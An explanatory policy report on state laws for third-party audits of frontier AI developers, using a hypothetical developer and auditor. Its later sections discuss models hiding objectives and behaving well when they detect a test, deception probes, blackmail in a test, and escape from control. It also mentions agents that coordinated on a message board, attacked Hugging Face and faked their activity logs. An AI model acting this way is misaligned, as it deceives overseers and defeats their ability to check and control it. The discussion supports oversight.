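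SB 813 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can become an IVO. The agency must consider applicants' technical expertise, their methods for assessing risk, and their independence from the companies they assess. An IVO may charge reasonable market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for reasons such as a conflict of interest or a false statement in an audit report.

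To develop the criteria, the agency must set up working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know how the models work, but they will also help write criteria for the people who may examine their employers.

SB 813 would require each IVO to report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes in its funding that affect its independence. These reports would not have to include what the IVO found at any company. If Larch hired an IVO and disliked the result, the bill would not require Larch to publish it. Employers in New York City could also withhold audits in practice, and auditors there reported that some clients paid for an audit and then did so.

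SB 813 still gives developers some legal benefit from an audit, though less than it originally did. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, an audit performed to a standard identified under the bill is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can consider the audit without presuming that the developer was careful. Larch therefore has less incentive to seek an audit, but a poor audit would do less damage to a victim's case.

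AB 1405 regulates the auditors. By 1 January 2029, the same agency must create a public registry where people can report an auditor's misconduct, according to CalMatters. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An audit of Larch's compliance with SB 53 would probably be covered, because it would examine the controls Larch needs to comply with state law.

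According to LegiList, earlier versions of AB 1405 also had a provision covering auditors who had worked for the audited company in the previous 12 months. Illinois has no such waiting period, so a Larch engineer could join Harrow in May and audit her former colleagues in June, as long as Harrow disclosed any conflict of interest in its report.

The California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative told a legislative hearing that AI auditing lacked objective standards, and that a registry without them would encourage audits of inconsistent or questionable quality. A registration number could indeed make a poor auditor look trustworthy. SB 813 partly addresses the objection by requiring criteria for IVOs a year before the registry is due, but an auditor can register without becoming an IVO.

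The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national requirements.

### Virginia's study

Virginia acted before Illinois and California but has done less than either so far. Its HB 797 became law on 8 April 2026 and took effect on 1 July, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026). The law directs a legislative commission on technology to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that supports auditing, expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027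 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

A licence would let the state decide who may work as an auditor. Like California's registry, it would not by itself require anyone to hire one.

### The ASSURE Act

On 7 December 2026, the first day of California's new legislative session, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would amend and rename SB 53. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would also cover more companies and the development of models. The bill had only been introduced, so it imposed no duties.

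The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) explains that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary reports. Under the bill, the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to work inside large frontier developers. Developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them.

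An embedded evaluator could watch Larch run its biology test and question the missing graduates before the release. Harrow found out months later. The evaluator might also notice problems that no annual report would mention. An evaluator who heard about the OpenAI agents' message board in May 2026 could have asked about it before the attack on Hugging Face, though OpenAI's own security staff missed the warning signs in July.

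The bill would also require developers to report loss-of-control incidents like the one that happened that summer. A developer would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a developer disclose information about it. An evaluator who finds a danger needs someone with the authority to act on it.

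The bill would impose the heaviest duties on more companies. It defines a large frontier developer as one that spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A start-up that spent $150 million and had no revenue would qualify, although SB 53 does not require it to have a safety plan. The bill would also lower the compute threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations, a tenth of the current figure, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

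In October, Johnson (2026) reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that Newsom had asked a group of experts to advise him on embedded evaluators and on what counts as an adequate audit. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI policy and supports AB 1, says the bill implements the recommendations of the administration's report and in places goes further. He lists the Assembly's speaker as a co-author and the state's Department of Justice as a co-sponsor, so the bill starts with more official support than most. He expects legislators to fix technical problems in the text.

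A federal law could still displace some of California's proposed rules. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of those on testing and controlling AI development.

The table shows where each measure stood in early December 2026.

| Measure | Status | Must anyone have an audit? | Who chooses the auditor? | Main date |
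|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Yes, every large frontier developer, annually | The developer | Audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law | No | A company that wants an audit | Criteria for IVOs due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Law | No, but auditors must register to do covered audits | A company that wants an audit | Registry due by 1 January 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | No | Nobody yet | Licensing bill possible in early 2027 |
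| California AB 1 (ASSURE Act) | Introduced on 7 December 2026 | Large frontier developers would have embedded evaluators | The state | None until the bill passes |

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois forbids Larch to pay Harrow more for a favourable report, but Larch can hire someone else the following year. If Harrow hopes to keep the $600,000-a-year contract for ten years, angering Larch in the first year could cost it $5.4 million in future fees. Harrow's staff would know this without being told. Harrow could also sell Larch other services, such as cybersecurity advice, because the act does not define a "financial interest" or expressly prohibit consulting work.

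The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which risk their reputations whenever they approve a company's accounts. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the energy company Enron's accounts. The example supports the Coalition's point that a fraud can destroy an auditor, but that risk did not stop Arthur Andersen from approving the accounts, and investors learned of the problem too late.

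Reputation may be an even weaker safeguard for AI auditors than for financial auditors. People often discover false accounts when a company runs out of money, but they might never discover a poor audit of Larch's biology test if nobody misused the model. Harrow could therefore do careless work for years without damaging its reputation.

Legislators could have the state charge developers a fee and assign an auditor to each one, so that an auditor's next contract would not depend on pleasing the developer. Illinois already charges large developers fees to cover the cost of administering its act. The ASSURE Act would have the state assign the embedded evaluators, so developers could not choose lenient ones. Evaluators who work beside a developer's engineers every day may still come to share the engineers' assumptions.

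### Whether enough auditors exist

There will be few audits at first. Brookings estimated that SB 53 covers five to eight companies, and Illinois uses the same thresholds. If each audit took ten people three months, eight audits would be a year's work for 20 full-time workers. Large accounting firms could easily supply that many people.

But few of those people would know how to judge a test of a frontier model, and many who do have worked for a developer or own shares in one. Illinois requires only that the audit firm have experience employing or contracting technical experts. Harrow could meet this requirement with one specialist and nine accountants. The accountants could confirm that forty graduates took the test, but they might not notice that the testers had left the model's refusals on, which would make it look less capable than it was.

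The market for auditors will have two years less to grow under Illinois's law than it would have had under the clause dropped from SB 53. Illinois's first audits will also begin before California has to have its registry in place, although auditors should be able to consult California's criteria for IVOs by then.

Johnson reports that more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 supporting standards for independent evaluators. He also identifies conflicts of interest and the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology as unsolved problems. Someone auditing a model that can write software, give medical advice and plan experiments has to decide which of its abilities to test, whereas an accountant knows which accounts to examine.

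### Confidentiality

Larch has good reasons to control what auditors take away. An attacker could use a document explaining how Larch's model almost helped someone grow a pathogen, and a competitor could learn from Larch's training methods. Having auditors read the records at Larch's offices reduces both risks.

The restrictions also make Harrow's work harder to check. If its staff can't keep copies of the test records, another auditor who doubts their conclusion has to ask Larch for access. Under rules like those in SB 53, Larch also decides what to redact from the public version. It would have trouble defending the fact that only twelve graduates took the test as a trade secret, but it might argue that the details of the test are a trade secret.

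Illinois officials mostly see the same audit information as the public. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can request the audit report, but Illinois's act lets the developer redact their copy. California's SB 1047 would have let that state's attorney general demand the full report. Illinois could adopt the same rule without exposing developers' secrets, because its public records law exempts unredacted audit reports held by the two offices from disclosure.

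### What tests of behaviour can support

Even an expert auditor with full access to the records may be unable to establish some of what the public wants to know. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that AI laws increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control, while most tests examine only what a model does. A model that hides an objective during a test can produce the same answers as one that has no such objective.

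Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that Larch's model has a hidden objective. A model without one passes the test 99% of the time, and a model with one passes 95% of the time because it detects the test and behaves well. After a pass, the probability of a hidden objective is (0.10 × 0.95) ÷ (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.99), or about 9.6%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. If a model with a hidden objective passed only 10% of the time, a pass would be reassuring because it would lower the probability to 1.1%.

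Seth and Sankarapu define the "audit gap" as the difference between the access independent evaluators would need to verify a law's safety claims and the access they usually get. They rank access on five levels: seeing only a model's outputs, reading documents about it, examining parts of its internal workings, having full internal access, and having evaluators embedded by the state. They compared 21 laws, policies and voluntary frameworks, and gave SB 53 the worst of their three ratings because evaluators do not routinely have the access needed to verify claims about catastrophic abilities.

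That rating depends on reading more into SB 53 than it strictly requires. The act requires developers to describe and follow their own methods, but not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can comply with a law even if no one can verify the underlying safety claim. They also write that SB 53 dropped SB 1047's civil penalties, which overstates the contrast because SB 53 has its own fines.

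One proposal is for laws to limit reliance on behavioural tests and for evaluators to also examine what happens inside a model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In an experiment cited in the proposal, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Those figures are impressive, but deception may be rare. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, a probe that caught 95 of them would also flag about 10,000 honest ones. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged responses would be deceptive. The probe would still save an auditor from reading the other 990,000, but each flag would need further investigation.

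Researchers also disagree about how useful these internal methods are. Seth and Sankarapu report that some of the more ambitious interpretability techniques performed worse than simple probes, and that researchers at Google DeepMind have moved away from trying to explain models completely. But they also cite a blind exercise in which teams with interpretability tools did much better at finding a model's hidden objectives than a team without access to the data. They conclude that internal methods are necessary but not yet good enough to settle the question alone.

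There are several replies to their argument. First, they accept in their own paper that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has an ability. If graduates using Larch's model succeed at growing the microbe far more often than the others, the auditor has evidence of danger whatever the model's internal activity looks like. A behavioural test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability.

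An auditor can also examine safeguards without knowing a model's motives. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which giving models a way to escalate a problem greatly reduced how often they used blackmail in a test. They argue that the underlying tendency remained, which is a fair objection to calling the model safe. An auditor could still check whether Larch's security would contain a model that tried to escape, but would have to be careful with the model's own activity logs, because some agents in the Hugging Face attack faked theirs.

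The argument is also weaker against Illinois's audits than against more ambitious ones. Harrow mostly has to find out what Larch's staff did, and it can count graduates and read minutes without looking inside the model. Embedded evaluators who had to judge whether a model was safe would face the problem directly and would need access to the model's internal workings to make much progress.

Auditors can avoid some false reassurance by wording their conclusions narrowly. Harrow could truthfully report that Larch ran every test in its plan and that none detected deception, but those tests alone would not establish that the model would never deceive anyone.
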